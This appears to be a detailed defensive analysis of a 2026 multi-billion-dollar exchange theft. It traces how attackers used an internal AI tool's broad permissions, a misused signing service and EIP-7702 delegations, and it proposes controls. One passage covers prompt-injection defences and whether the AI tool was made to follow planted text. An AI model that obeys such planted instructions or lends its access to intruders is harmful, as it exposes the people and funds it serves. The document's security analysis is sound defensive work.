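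Binance's Agent OS, a customer product launched in August 2026, leaves much of this decision to the user. It lets AI agents trade on customers' accounts without built-in loss limits, so a customer who wants a limit has to set one on a subaccount, according to OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade Without Built-In Loss* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards. Nothing connects Agent OS to the theft. A subaccount is a sensible way to contain a bad agent because the agent can lose only the money in it. But customers who never change the settings get no protection, and neither do engineers who connect an internal tool with its default permissions.

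A short-lived deployment token would have been less useful to the attackers. If it had expired after an hour, a copy taken on 20 October would not have worked on the 29th. Binance has not said how long the token lasted or when the attackers copied it. Expiry would not have been a complete defence, because attackers who still controlled A's computer could have waited for him to obtain a new token. But they would have had to be active on his machine on the day of the theft, which would have given Binance another chance to detect them. Requiring the engineer to touch a physical security key for each new token is a stronger defence, because malware can't touch the key, but it is inconvenient for people who deploy software thirty times a day.

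A company can require the tool to get the owner's approval before it does anything to another person's computer. If the tool instead asks the person making the request, the attackers on B's computer can click "yes" themselves. The approval request should go to the owner, preferably on a phone, and describe the action in plain words, such as "Engineer B wants to run a program on your laptop." A and C would then have had a reason to call B. This works only while such requests are rare. Someone who receives forty a day will start approving them without reading them, so a company should check how often people refuse and how long they take to decide.

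Owner approval doesn't help against planted code that runs in A's own session, because there is never a request concerning another person's computer to approve. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a more relevant design. One model receives only the user's request and writes a small program to carry it out. Another reads untrusted material, such as emails, but cannot run anything. A conventional program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against the company's rules before every action. On a standard set of agent tasks, this system completed 77% with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. A company might accept that loss for a tool that can reach engineers' computers. But the design treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers little protection if attackers type the request from a stolen account.

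Logs would not have stopped the attackers from using the tool, but the theft came nine days later, which left time to detect them. A useful log records who made each request, what the tool read, which command it ran and on which computer. The company should keep the log on a separate server where neither the tool nor its users can alter it, because Binance said the malware deleted activity logs. It could then set an alert for unusual activity, such as an engineer's account reaching two wallet engineers' computers for the first time on the same day. The alert would sometimes be a false alarm, but in a company with few wallet engineers, an analyst could call each of them to check.

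### A worked example: how far one stolen account reaches

The numbers in this example are invented. Binance has not published its own.

Suppose a company has 980 engineers and 20 support staff, each with a laptop, and 200 test servers. Each engineer may control their own laptop and four of the test servers. Each support worker may control all 1,000 laptops but no servers. The company introduces an AI tool that can run commands on all 1,200 machines and lets every employee use it, and an attacker then steals one employee's account.

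| Rule for the tool | Machines reached from an engineer's account | Machines reached from a support worker's account | Average over all 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared permissions: the tool uses its own access for everyone | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Per-user permissions: the tool may do only what the user may do | 5 | 1,000 | 24.9 |
| Per-user permissions, and owners must approve access to their laptops | 5 | 1 | 4.9 |

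The average in the middle row is (980 × 5 + 20 × 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 24.9. Per-user permissions cut the average reach by a factor of about 48. The 20 support accounts make up four fifths of the remaining reach, so a company that already has per-user permissions should restrict those accounts next. The approval rule does this if owners refuse requests they did not expect.

If ten of the laptops belong to wallet engineers, shared permissions let a thief with an ordinary engineer's account reach all ten. With per-user permissions, the thief can't reach any of them unless the stolen account belongs to one of those ten engineers.

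The table counts only the first step, so it makes per-user permissions look safer than they are. Each test server has about 20 users (980 × 4 ÷ 200). An attacker who controls four servers can wait for colleagues to log in and try to steal their credentials. This may expose about 19 other people if the same team uses all four servers, or about 74 if the four groups of users do not overlap. Some of them might work on wallets. This conventional lateral movement takes time, leaves more traces and can fail.

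### AI failure or ordinary lateral movement?

Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the new thing about the theft was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did. He considers the rest conventional: a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and "an over-broad deployment permission", in the newspaper's paraphrase. "None of it required a model," he added. He was referring to those other steps, so his remark doesn't settle whether the step involving the AI tool required a model.

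Segal also calls the theft the first large incident whose public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. That claim depends heavily on the word "large", since the Nx malware used its victims' own AI assistants more than a year earlier. But those assistants searched the computers they were on, while Binance says its tool helped the attackers reach other people's computers.

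This was arguably ordinary lateral movement in which the AI was incidental. Attackers have used powerful administrative software for years, because software that can update every computer can also be used to infect them. In July 2021, criminals without any AI tool exploited flaws in Kaseya's remote management product to spread ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, to as many as 1,500 businesses. If Binance's tool had a service account with access to engineers' machines, a plain web page with a command box and the same access would have been just as dangerous.

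Few companies, however, would give every engineer such a web page. Usually only a handful of trained administrators use remote management software, while an AI assistant is meant for all staff, and companies connect it to more and more systems to make it useful. An ordinary employee's account can then give access to an administrator's powers. An assistant can also explain a company's internal systems to attackers who have never seen them, whereas attackers using a management program have to learn for themselves which server does what.

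One way to decide between these views is to imagine a tool with the same permissions but no language model. If the attackers could still have taken over A's and C's computers, the permissions were at fault, and a more careful model would have made little difference. If they succeeded only because the model followed planted text, or because they persuaded it to ignore a restriction, the AI failed. The distinction affects the repair, because a company that mistakes a permissions problem for a model problem may buy a newer model and connect it through the same service account, leaving the permissions unchanged.

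The public evidence supports calling the tool a route that the attackers used, but does not show that the model malfunctioned or that a person or program deceived it. Constantin opens her summary of Binance's report by writing that the hackers used an internal AI tool "to take control of the exchange's wallets", but later writes that they used it to control two developers' systems, which is what Binance reported. The tool did not empty the wallets, and to reach the money the attackers still needed the token, a container and a script that misused the signing service. They could get the token because of a broad permission on A's laptop, a permission that would have been dangerous even in a company with no AI tools.

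### Did the attackers use AI of their own?

Several news stories make a separate claim, that the hackers used AI systems themselves. The evidence for it is thinner than the headlines suggest.

Security experts believe that North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people, according to *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026). *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers told Bloomberg that recent techniques of TraderTraitor, the North Korean hacking operation that the FBI blames for the theft, point to wider use of AI, perhaps in choosing which companies to attack. Both stories appeared on 2 November, the day before Binance published its report, so the experts could not have drawn on the report's account of the fake interviews or the internal tool. Their comments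 on the hackers' habits make some use of AI in this theft plausible but do not identify any step in which it was used.

EconoTimes also cites figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, which attributed 89% of reported losses from crypto hacks in 2026 to North Korean hackers. One very large theft could raise that share as easily as better hacking methods could.

The claim is still believable. A language model can write a recruiter's messages in fluent English, invent a plausible company and search thousands of professional profiles for people who work on wallets, and by late 2026 anyone could do this cheaply. A patient team could do the same work without a model, so polished messages prove little about whether one was used, and the interviews with Engineer B would fit either explanation.

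Companies that run AI models could provide better evidence, because they can see how customers use the models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, and described which parts of the work the agent did. No AI company has published anything comparable about the Binance theft. If the attackers ran a downloadable model on their own computers, no provider would have a record, and investigators would need to find the prompts or the model on equipment the attackers had used.

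## Guarding the service that signs transfers

The attackers needed Binance's signing service because a deployment token can start programs on a company's servers but cannot sign a payment. They reached the service on 29 October. According to Binance's report, as described in *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (Markovic, 2026), they logged in to Engineer C's computer with credentials stolen from Engineer A, deployed a container and ran a malicious script that launched the attack. The first coins left Binance's wallets at 20:05.

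### From a stolen login to 233 million XRP

It would be odd for A's credentials to open C's computer. A may have had administrator rights over colleagues' computers, which would itself be a serious weakness. But the attackers had controlled C's computer since 20 October, so they more probably used A's credentials from there to get into the servers.

The container probably mattered because it ran on company servers. A company normally keeps its signing service on an internal network and lets it accept requests only from other company servers, so a request sent straight from a laptop would fail. A script in a container on those servers sends its requests from inside the network, just as the real withdrawal software does. If the signing service accepted any request from there, the attackers needed nothing more. If it also required a password or certificate, the script must have found one, perhaps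 in the container itself, because companies often give containers such credentials at startup.

When a customer withdraws money, an exchange's software normally checks the customer's balance, the destination and the amount, then draws up a payment and sends it for signing. Binance says that the attackers started transactions "outside the normal withdrawal process", so they skipped any of these checks that came before signing. The company is now reviewing its "signing policy coverage", a phrase that suggests it also had rules at the signing stage, but that they did not cover every kind of request.

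Between 20:05 and 20:09, five hot wallets sent 233.46 million XRP to one address. According to Binance, wallets on the Solana and Optimism blockchains then sent 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP, and 18,270 bitcoin followed. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) adds 612.7 million USDT on the Tron blockchain. All of these were ordinary payments, and each needed its own signature. FintecDaily's version of Blockaid's write-up puts the OP transfer later, after the large Ethereum withdrawal at 20:24. Anyone can check the order by looking up the time of the OP transfer.

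Binance could have known that thieves were attacking signing systems in this way. Deloitte Tohmatsu's *Cybersecurity Issues and Countermeasures in Crypto-Asset-Related Businesses* (2026), a study on the website of Japan's financial regulator, appeared four months before the theft. It describes attacks in which thieves tampered with the software around a signing key, without stealing the key itself, so that the legitimate signing process sent them the money. In September another exchange, Bitget, lost $387 million in the same way, according to Donnelly.

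### What an account signs under EIP-7702

An ordinary Ethereum account used to work on the principle of one signature, one transaction. To send away its ether and 63 kinds of token, the owner had to sign 64 times. EIP-7702 lets the owner hand such work to a smart contract, which can bundle many payments into one transaction. It works like this:

1. Somebody publishes a smart contract on the blockchain, where it gets an address.
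2. The account's key signs a delegation. This short message contains the blockchain on which it is valid, the address of the contract, and the account's nonce, a running count that goes up with every transaction the account sends. It contains no amount, no recipient and no expiry date.
3. Anyone can put the signed delegation into a special kind of transaction, called type 4, and pay the fee. The account itself does not have to send anything.
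4. The network's computers check the signature and the nonce. If both are right, they write a pointer to the contract into the account's record and raise the nonce by one.
5. From then on, whenever somebody sends a command to the account, the contract's code runs with the account's full powers.

The contract's author decides whose commands it accepts. A contract meant for bundling payments would accept commands only from the account's owner. The network does not check whose commands a contract accepts, so a delegation to a thief's contract is as valid as any other.

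A delegation is a stronger permission than the token allowance many Ethereum users know, which lets a contract move one kind of token up to a set amount. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* explains that under a delegation, the contract acts as the account and can access everything the account controls in a single transaction.

A delegation lasts until the account's key signs a new one that replaces or clears it. Switching to a new key does not remove the delegation, because an Ethereum address is computed from its key, so a new key creates a new address. The old address stays delegated, and anything customers or colleagues still send there is exposed. A company that uses MPC can issue new shares of the same key, which makes stolen shares useless but leaves the delegation in place.

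The wallet's original key still works after a delegation. Blockaid notes that Binance's normal customer withdrawals kept leaving the wallet as the attackers' delegation took effect, so nobody would have noticed a fault.

### Fifty delegations and one call

The attackers prepared in public. About 37 hours before the main withdrawal, they began funding an Ethereum address with small sums from Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many people's coins to hide where they came from. Onchain Diary counted three transfers, totaling about 0.294 ETH. The attackers used this money to rehearse the takeover on three wallets of their own, moving between $2 and $6 each time. At 15:59 on 29 October, they published the contract they would use on Binance. It accepted commands only from their address. One function sent all of a wallet's coins to a chosen recipient, and another let the wallet give commands to other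 contracts.

The attackers targeted Binance 14, an account that had sent 18.9 million transactions. A delegation is valid only if its nonce matches the account's next transaction number when the delegation reaches the blockchain, and Binance 14 was sending payments to customers so often that this number kept changing. So the attackers got signatures on fifty delegations, identical except for their nonces, which ran from 18,914,775 to 18,914,824. They submitted all fifty in one transaction at 20:20:59.

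The analysts disagree on how many of the fifty delegations took effect. Onchain Diary writes that the batch used up all fifty nonces. Blockaid and Donnelly write that one matched, which Donnelly identifies as 18,914,809. Ethereum processes such a list in order and raises the wallet's nonce after each delegation it accepts. If the expected nonce was 18,914,809, that delegation and the 15 after it would have taken effect if the list was in ascending order, but only one would have if it was in descending order. All fifty could have taken effect only if the expected nonce was 18,914,775. The wallet's nonce just before and after the transaction would show how many did. In every case, Binance 14 ended up pointing to the attackers' contract.

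If Donnelly's number is correct, and the attackers started their range at the number that was due when they requested the signatures, then Binance 14 sent 34 transactions of its own before the batch arrived. In that case, a single delegation would almost certainly have failed.

At 20:24:23, after 3 minutes and 24 seconds, the attackers sent the wallet one command. It moved about 167,464 ETH, 1.615 billion USDT and some 60 other kinds of token to a new address, and left exactly 1 ETH behind. Donnelly values the stolen tokens at about $2.53 billion, 64% of it in USDT.

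Onchain Diary checked these figures against the Ethereum record and published the transaction identifiers so that readers can repeat the work. It found 167,464.25 ETH and 1,615,409,498.97 USDT, which matches Blockaid's figures. It also used the fifty signatures to identify the signing account, which was Binance 14 every time. It then read the pointer in the wallet's record and found that it led to the attackers' contract.

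The theft went on for hours, partly with new signatures and partly without. The times after 20:09 come from Blockaid.

| Time on 29 October (UTC) | What the attackers took | What they needed signed |
|---|---|---|
| 20:05 to 20:09 | 233.46 million XRP from five wallets | Ordinary payments |
| 20:20:59 | Nothing yet, only control of Binance 14 | Fifty delegations |
| 20:24:23 | About $2.53 billion from Binance 14 | Nothing new |
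| 20:24:47 | 28,005.6 ETH, 55.7 million USDT and other tokens from the wallet Binance 16 | Ordinary payments |
| By about 20:36 | 74.6 million ARB and 8,426 ETH from four wallets on Arbitrum; 1.81 million AVAX and 8.41 million USDT from four on Avalanche | Ordinary payments |
| From 20:41:23 | 780 million USDC, then another 43 million | Nothing new |
| 21:44 | 200 million USDT and 13 other tokens that had reached Binance 14 since the first withdrawal | Nothing new |

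The USDC, a stablecoin issued by Circle, was in a separate smart contract account whose rules let only the Binance 14 wallet move it. The attackers controlled Binance 14, so they used their contract's second function to make the wallet order the transfer.

### Did anyone steal a key?

In its write-up, Blockaid blames a leaked private key, while Binance has found no evidence of a leak and blames misuse of its signing service. The fifty signatures are consistent with both explanations, because a signature doesn't show who requested it or where it was computed.

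Blockaid itself was divided on whether a key had leaked. *EIP-7702 and a Tornado Cash wallet* (Chowdhary, 2026), published on 30 October, quotes the company's chief executive, Ido Ben-Natan, on the preliminary assessment: "We don't think a key was leaked." Ben-Natan thought the attackers had compromised the signing infrastructure, which is close to what Binance says. The write-up, which FintecDaily carried in Chinese translation, dates from the first hours, when the attack was still in progress. Outsiders then knew only that a wallet had signed something it should not have. The write-up therefore deserves little weight on this point, although it is careful and useful on the transactions themselves.

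The attackers' method also favours Binance's version. They made ordinary payments from well over a dozen wallets on several blockchains. Doing that with stolen keys would have required many keys, whereas access to the signing service would have been enough on its own. A copy of Binance 14's key, for example, would have been useless on Solana, which uses a different signature formula from Ethereum. But someone who broke into a place where Binance stored many keys could also have obtained all the keys needed.

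The delegation also suggests that the attackers had got into the signing service rather than copied the keys. Access to a signing service can end at any minute, so an attacker has good reason to set up something that outlasts it, whereas someone with a copy of a key can sign at any time. In Blockaid's timeline, the ordinary payments end by about 20:36 and the later thefts all go through the delegation. Attackers who held the keys could have kept taking new deposits from the other wallets. This isn't proof, because those wallets may no longer have held enough to be worth the trouble.

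Binance's internal records would be better evidence. If the attackers used the signing service, every machine that took part in the signing should have logged fifty requests for delegations, and an intruder who deleted the logs on one machine may have missed those on the others. A signature on the blockchain with no matching record on any machine would suggest that somebody produced it elsewhere.

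Investigators could also look for mathematical evidence that the attackers had a whole copy of the key. Every Ethereum signature uses a one-time secret number as well as the key. Ordinary wallet software usually calculates that number from the key and the message, so anyone with the key can reproduce the signature exactly. MPC machines usually choose the number together at random. If Binance retired the wallet, it could safely combine the key shares and sign the fifty delegations again with ordinary software. Signatures identical to the originals would show that the attackers had the whole key. A mismatch would prove little, because a thief can also choose the number at random.

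Outsiders can meanwhile watch whether Binance keeps using the wallets that the attackers emptied. Money is never safe at an address again once someone has copied its key, so continued use would at least be consistent with Binance's account that the keys were not copied.

The repairs Binance has to make depend on whether its keys leaked or its signing service was compromised. Chowdhary writes that a company can replace stolen keys and end the damage, whereas a compromised signing system signs whatever the attacker queues. That is broadly right, but a new key would not have ended the damage for Binance 14, because of the delegation. If keys leaked, Binance must move everything to new addresses and find out how the keys were copied. If the service was compromised, Binance can keep the addresses but has to change who may request a signature and what the signers check.

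### Why splitting the key did not help

If Binance is right, MPC kept the key safe, but the machines that held the shares signed the attackers' requests. Whether such machines can detect a false request depends on the data they receive. An Ethereum signature covers a digest, a 32-byte string computed from the full message. In a simple setup, the signing service computes the digest and sends only that to the machines. Because a digest looks like random data, the machines cannot distinguish a customer's $100 withdrawal from a delegation that gives away the wallet, and three machines offer no more protection against a false request than one.

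The machines can protect transfers better if each receives the full message, computes the digest itself and applies its own rules before contributing to the signature. If all three must take part, one refusal is enough to prevent the signature. But companies prefer to run the same software and rules on all three because this is cheaper to maintain, so all three machines share any gap in the rules. An administrator who can change all three creates the same weakness. To make the machines independent, a company has to have different people write the rules for each one and accept that the machines will sometimes block a legitimate payment because their rules disagree.

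### How much of the loss was EIP-7702's fault?

The EIP-7702 delegation was the most unusual part of the theft, and some early coverage focused on it. Counting only the large transfers, the attackers used it to take about $3.55 billion, or 56% of the $6.34 billion Binance lost: the $2.53 billion from Binance 14, the 823 million USDC and the 200 million USDT taken at 21:44. They took the other $2.8 billion or so with ordinary payments, of a kind that exchanges were signing long before EIP-7702 existed.

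The attackers would probably have stolen much of the 56% without the delegation. Anyone who could get a delegation signed for Binance 14 could presumably also have got payments signed, as they did for Binance 16 24 seconds after the great withdrawal. Two payments would have been enough to take all the ether and USDT. The delegation mattered only once the attackers could no longer get new signatures. If they had lost that ability by 20:41, they needed the delegation to take the USDC and the later USDT, which came to just over $1 billion, or 16% of the total. If they could still get signatures then, they needed it only for the roughly $200 million taken from 21:44 onward, or 3%.

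The design is still open to fair criticism. Ethereum's developers gave this power to every ordinary account, and owners who have no use for it cannot switch it off. A delegation never expires unless the contract's author builds in a limit, which a thief would not do. An expiry date in the signed message would have caused honest users little inconvenience. The feature also made the theft harder to stop, because closing the signing service does not affect a delegation that is already on the blockchain.

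The fault lies mainly with a signing system that would sign a delegation for a wallet holding $2.5 billion, rather than with EIP-7702. Somebody who can get a wallet to sign anything they want can already empty it without that feature. Blockaid confirmed four incidents involving EIP-7702 in the first half of 2026, with combined losses of about $1.08 million, so the feature had not caused large thefts by itself. Binance also had 17 months between the launch of EIP-7702 and the theft to tell its signers to refuse delegations.

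### Checks at the moment of signing

The easiest control to add is a ban on unfamiliar types of message. An exchange's hot wallet pays customers, moves coins between the company's own wallets and perhaps carries out some routine commands. The signers can keep a list of these tasks and refuse everything else. A delegation starts with a fixed byte that distinguishes it from a payment, so the signers can easily recognise it if they receive the full message and not just the digest.

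The exchange has to update such a list whenever it adds a blockchain or Ethereum gains a new feature, and a team under pressure to launch a new coin may add a general exception that is meant to be temporary. The number of exceptions, and how long each has been open, is a good measure of whether the rule is still effective. The list would have stopped the delegations on 29 October, but not the XRP, bitcoin or other ordinary payments.

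To stop unauthorized transfers, an independent program has to check each payment before it is signed. It can look for a customer's withdrawal request with the same coin, amount and address. The 233.46 million XRP would have matched no request. Transfers between the company's own wallets don't come from customer requests, so the program also needs a fixed list of company addresses, and changing that list should require several people. An attacker who can write to the database of requests can invent a customer and a withdrawal, so the program should read the requests from a system that the wallet engineers' accounts cannot change.

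Blockaid sells another kind of check, called Cosigner. It simulates each proposed transaction, including any delegations, and by default rejects a harmful one even if everyone at the exchange has approved it. Blockaid says its system classed the delegation of Binance 14 as malicious the first time it saw the transaction, because an ordinary account was handing control to an untrusted address. The claim is believable because the transaction was very unusual, but Blockaid is describing its own product, and the theft gives it an opportunity to sell more of it.

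Blockaid's write-up calls Cosigner the decisive defence against the theft of a key, which is hard to reconcile with its account of Cosigner as a check within the exchange's own signing process. A thief with a complete key can sign on another computer and bypass that check. Cosigner would stop such a thief only if the blockchain also required its approval, or if the thief's copy of the key lacked a share that Cosigner held. It would have been most useful if the attackers misused the signing service, as Binance says they did.

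Deloitte Tohmatsu recommends extra approvals, limits on use, detection of unusual activity and automatic suspension for exchanges that rely on outside firms for tasks such as signing. The same measures make sense for a service that an exchange runs itself. An automatic suspension after the XRP transfers would have had nearly 12 minutes to take effect before the delegation of Binance 14. Staff can also approve large payments by hand. A known weakness of this method is that people approve what their screens show them, so each approver needs a device that decodes the transaction independently of the system that proposed it.

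### What an hourly limit would save, and what it would cost

A limit on the total amount that can be transferred out each hour works without judging which payments are suspicious. Thieves can still steal, but only up to the limit each hour. The limit also delays honest customers' withdrawals on days when many of them want their money at once.

In this example, the wallet holds $2.53 billion, as Binance 14 did on 29 October, and the other figures are invented. Customers normally withdraw $60 million an hour. During a market scare, they try to withdraw $500 million an hour for three hours, then demand returns to normal. The signers refuse all delegations and let no more than a fixed amount leave in any 60-minute period. Requests above the limit wait in a queue. Once a theft begins, staff need two hours to shut the thieves out.

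| Hourly limit | Most that thieves can take in two hours | Queue at the end of the scare | Longest wait for a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.53 billion | None | None |
| $500 million | $1 billion | None | None |
| $200 million | $400 million | $900 million | 4.5 hours |
| $100 million | $200 million | $1.2 billion | 12 hours |

With an hourly limit of $200 million, requests during the scare exceed what the wallet can pay by $300 million an hour. After three hours the queue reaches $900 million, and a customer who joins it then waits 900 ÷ 200 = 4.5 hours. On a normal day nobody waits. The limit cuts the possible theft by $2.13 billion, or 84%. Lowering it to $100 million would cut the possible theft by another $200 million but raise the longest wait to 12 hours.

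The queue may harm an exchange more than the calculated delay alone would. Customers who cannot withdraw during a scare may conclude that the exchange has run out of money, and more of them will then try to withdraw. A company can reduce this risk by letting small withdrawals go first, or by having staff raise the limit after a check. Attackers could then try to steal the power to raise the limit, so it must not be available from an engineer's ordinary laptop.

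The result depends heavily on how long the staff need. If they need four hours instead of two, the thieves can take $800 million under the limit of $200 million an hour. The signers themselves have to count the money leaving, because the attackers went around the withdrawal software on 29 October and a counter there would have recorded nothing. The signers also have to apply one limit to all the wallets combined. If each of twenty wallets has its own limit of $200 million, up to $4 billion can leave in an hour.

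An hourly limit would have been useless without the ban on delegations. A delegation contains no amount, so the signers would have counted it as zero, and the $2.53 billion would then have left without needing another signature from them.

An exchange can avoid this problem on Ethereum by putting its money in a smart contract that enforces the limit. The network's computers then reject any transfer above the limit, even one signed by a thief with a copy of the key. The account with the 823 million USDC was already a smart contract, but its only condition was that orders come from Binance 14. A daily maximum would have protected most of the money. Such contracts cost more in fees, though, and a mistake in their code can leave everything in them locked up or open to theft. Bitcoin has no comparable way to enforce an hourly limit, so the exchange would still rely on its signers for that.

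### Keeping less in the hot wallets

Keeping a smaller balance in the wallet limits the loss without relying on software that could fail. In the same example, a wallet with $500 million would cover more than eight hours of normal withdrawals but only one hour of the scare. Customers would then have to wait for staff to approve a transfer from a cold wallet. Binance 14 held more than 60 kinds of token, and each could run out separately, so staff would be refilling the wallet almost constantly.

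Frequent refills add risk because each one requires people to sign a large transfer from a cold wallet, and thieves exploited such a signing to steal Bybit's money. An exchange that halves its hot balances but doubles its cold-wallet signings has shifted part of the risk to those signings.

Splitting the same money among more hot wallets is easier but gives little protection. The attackers took coins from ten more of Binance's wallets within 12 minutes of the large withdrawal, according to Blockaid. Separate wallets limit a loss only if separate systems sign for them, with different credentials and administrators.

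Keeping a wallet's balance low also requires the company to stop sending money to it once thieves control it. On 29 October, coins kept arriving in Binance 14 after the attackers had emptied it, and they took those too at 21:44.

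## Halting the transfers once they had begun

The first stolen coins left Binance at 20:05 on 29 October and the last at 23:56, so halting the transfers during those nearly four hours would have reduced the loss. Binance has given exact times for both transfers but not for its first alert. AsiaOne reports only that the company received an internal alert about large transfers and began investigating.

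The time at which staff saw the alert is missing, and it matters greatly for judging their response. If they saw it by 20:09, when the XRP transfers ended, they had almost 12 minutes to shut down the signing service before the attackers took over Binance 14. If they saw it after 20:24, the largest withdrawal had already gone through, and outsiders may have noticed the theft before Binance did.

### Who noticed, and when

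Blockaid's system raised its alert 1 minute and 55 seconds after the withdrawal from Binance 14, according to FintecDaily, which puts it at 20:26:18. Within 11 minutes an automated analysis had identified the delegation. It also concluded, probably wrongly, that a private key had leaked.

The warning signs were visible to people outside the company. A wallet that had never contained code pointed to an unknown party's contract, then sent billions of dollars to an address with no history. Within 12 minutes that address had collected coins from 11 known exchange wallets on four blockchains. Blockaid notes that the delegation was public for 3 minutes and 24 seconds before the attackers used it, and argues that a company watching its own addresses could have reacted in that time. A program could have done so, but people would have struggled to read the alert, understand it and get a transaction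 onto the blockchain that quickly. Blockaid says its system classed the delegation as malicious when it first detected it, yet the alert it reports came more than five minutes after the delegation.

*How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Taylor Monahan, a researcher with the security collective SEAL, contacted Tether at 20:38. Binance told the public at 21:15, 70 minutes after the first transfer, that it was looking into a "potential security issue".

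A company may wait to announce a theft because a false alarm can start a rush of withdrawals and a vague statement raises questions it doesn't answer. But customers who don't know about the theft keep sending money in, and some of what they sent that night may have gone to the thieves.

### Why suspending withdrawals did not stop the theft

When an exchange suspends withdrawals, its software stops accepting customers' withdrawal requests, but the attackers' script bypassed that step and sent payments directly to the signing service. Once the attackers had the delegation, they could also empty Binance 14 without requesting a signature. Binance therefore had to cut off access to the signing service to stop the ordinary payments, and remove the delegation from the blockchain to stop transfers made through it.

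Binance has not said when it suspended withdrawals. Blockaid saw customers' payments still leaving Binance 14 as the delegation took effect, so the suspension came after 20:20:59. Binance acknowledges that transfers continued after the suspension. The ordinary payments may have ended by about 20:36 because Binance had shut the attackers out of the signing service, which would have been a quick response, but Binance has not said that this was the reason.

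The suspension was still worth ordering. It would have blocked any attempt by the attackers to withdraw through customers' accounts as well, and it made the delegation easier to revoke, because a new delegation must include the wallet's current transaction number, which stops changing when the wallet stops paying customers.

Binance also suspended deposits, but a blockchain cannot refuse a transfer to a valid address. Exchanges commonly run a program that moves customers' deposits into the hot wallets. If Binance's program kept running after 20:24, it was moving deposits to where the thieves could take them, and staff could have switched it off without signing anything. FintecDaily attributes the 200 million USDT that the attackers took at 21:44 to new deposits. Binance has not explained how those coins reached the hot wallets.

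### Revoking a delegation when no machine has the key

An account's owner revokes a delegation by using the account's key to sign a new one that names the zero address, an address of all zeros with no contract behind it. With an ordinary wallet, the owner can do this in a few minutes using standard software. That software would not work at Binance, because the key existed only as shares on several machines. Staff had to put the revocation into a form those machines would accept, have them sign it together, and submit the result. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that Binance had to develop a specific procedure for this, which the company says slowed the response.

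This explanation is accurate but incomplete, because the same machines had signed fifty delegations for the attackers that evening. A revocation has the same format as a delegation, with a different address, so the machines could have signed one. The delay probably had causes outside the machines. Unlike the attackers, Binance's engineers apparently had no working script, and they would have been writing one for a signing service they could no longer trust. If they had already shut the service down, they also had to restore part of it without letting the attackers back in.

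A careless revocation can also appear to work and then fail later. If Donnelly is right that only the delegation numbered 18,914,809 took effect, fifteen of the delegations the network skipped had higher numbers and could still take effect later. Anyone could copy one from the public ledger and resubmit it when the wallet's count reached its number, which would give the attackers control again. Customers' payments had probably moved the count past the numbers of all fifty delegations by midnight. But the attackers might have held more signed delegations that they never published, so Binance needed to find every delegation its machines had signed and move the count past the highest number.

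The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ETH, reached the blockchain at 23:56. If it came from Binance 14, that ether must have arrived after 20:24, when the attackers had left only 1 ETH there. Radar Digital reports that Binance completed the revocation for one wallet at 00:10 on 30 October, 3 hours and 49 minutes after the attackers' delegations reached the blockchain. Basis Desk's *Binance Details $6.34B Hot Wallet Exploit Path* (2026), a machine-written article, reports that all the delegations ended then. Both reports can be right, because Onchain Diary found that all fifty delegations belonged to Binance 14. A reader can check whether any other Binance account pointed to the attackers' contract that night.

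### How much left after the alarm

At least $1.03 billion, or 16% of the $6.34 billion stolen, left Binance after Blockaid's alert. This was the 823 million USDC taken from 20:41 onward, the 200 million USDT taken at 21:44 and the final 2,961.9 ETH, worth about $6.8 million at the price Basis Desk showed on 3 November.

The upper limit on the share taken after the alert is much less certain. About $2.98 billion had definitely gone before it, made up of $2.53 billion from Binance 14, roughly $300 million in XRP and $150 million from Binance 16. That leaves $3.36 billion, or 53% of the total. Most of the uncertainty is about when the 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $1.41 billion, and the more than 612 million USDT on Tron were taken. *币安60亿美元惊天窃案流程全复盘* (Azuma, 2026) puts both at about the same time as the transfer from Binance 16, which was 91 seconds before the alert. If both left before the alert,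 at most 21% was taken afterwards. This is consistent with *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (Novaknown, 2026), which says most of the money left in about 20 minutes from 20:05. The Bitcoin and Tron ledgers would show when these transfers took place.

| Moment (UTC) | Least that left afterwards | Share of $6.34 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 20:26:18, Blockaid's alert | $1.03 billion | 16% |
| 20:38, Monahan contacts Tether | $1.03 billion | 16% |
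| 21:15, Binance's first public statement | $207 million | 3% |
| 22:00, delegation still in place, according to Blockaid | $6.8 million | 0.1% |

The amount that left after Binance suspended withdrawals depends on the time of the suspension, which has not been published. If Binance suspended them before 20:41, at least $1.03 billion left afterwards. If it did so between the last USDC transfer and 21:44, the minimum is $207 million, and if later still, $6.8 million. These amounts are gross. A slow response cost Binance less than the amounts in the table only because the stablecoin issuers were able to freeze much of what left late.

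### What staff must be able to do within minutes

The amount saved doesn't rise steadily with the speed of the response, because one transaction took $2.53 billion, 40% of the money. Binance could have saved up to $6 billion by shutting down the signers before 20:20:59, about 16 minutes after the first XRP left. From then until 20:24:23, a revocation or a transfer of the coins to safety could still have saved the $2.53 billion. After that, no response could have kept it in the wallet. An organised team can act within 16 minutes, but acting within 3 minutes and 24 seconds requires software.

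Stopping the signers should take one command, sent from a system that wallet engineers' accounts can't reach. If customers normally withdraw $60 million an hour, a false alarm that stops the signers for 20 minutes delays $20 million in payments but loses none of it. An exchange can tolerate quite a few false alarms, though customers will start to worry if they happen every week.

The more serious difficulty is that an exchange needs signatures to rescue its own money. While the signers are off, it cannot revoke a delegation or move coins. One solution is for several people to keep a reserve set of key shares offline, on machines that will sign only revocations and transfers to a short list of the company's cold wallets. A thief who captured these machines could do little except move the company's money into those wallets. The shares themselves still have to be guarded, because anyone who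 collected enough of them would have a usable key.

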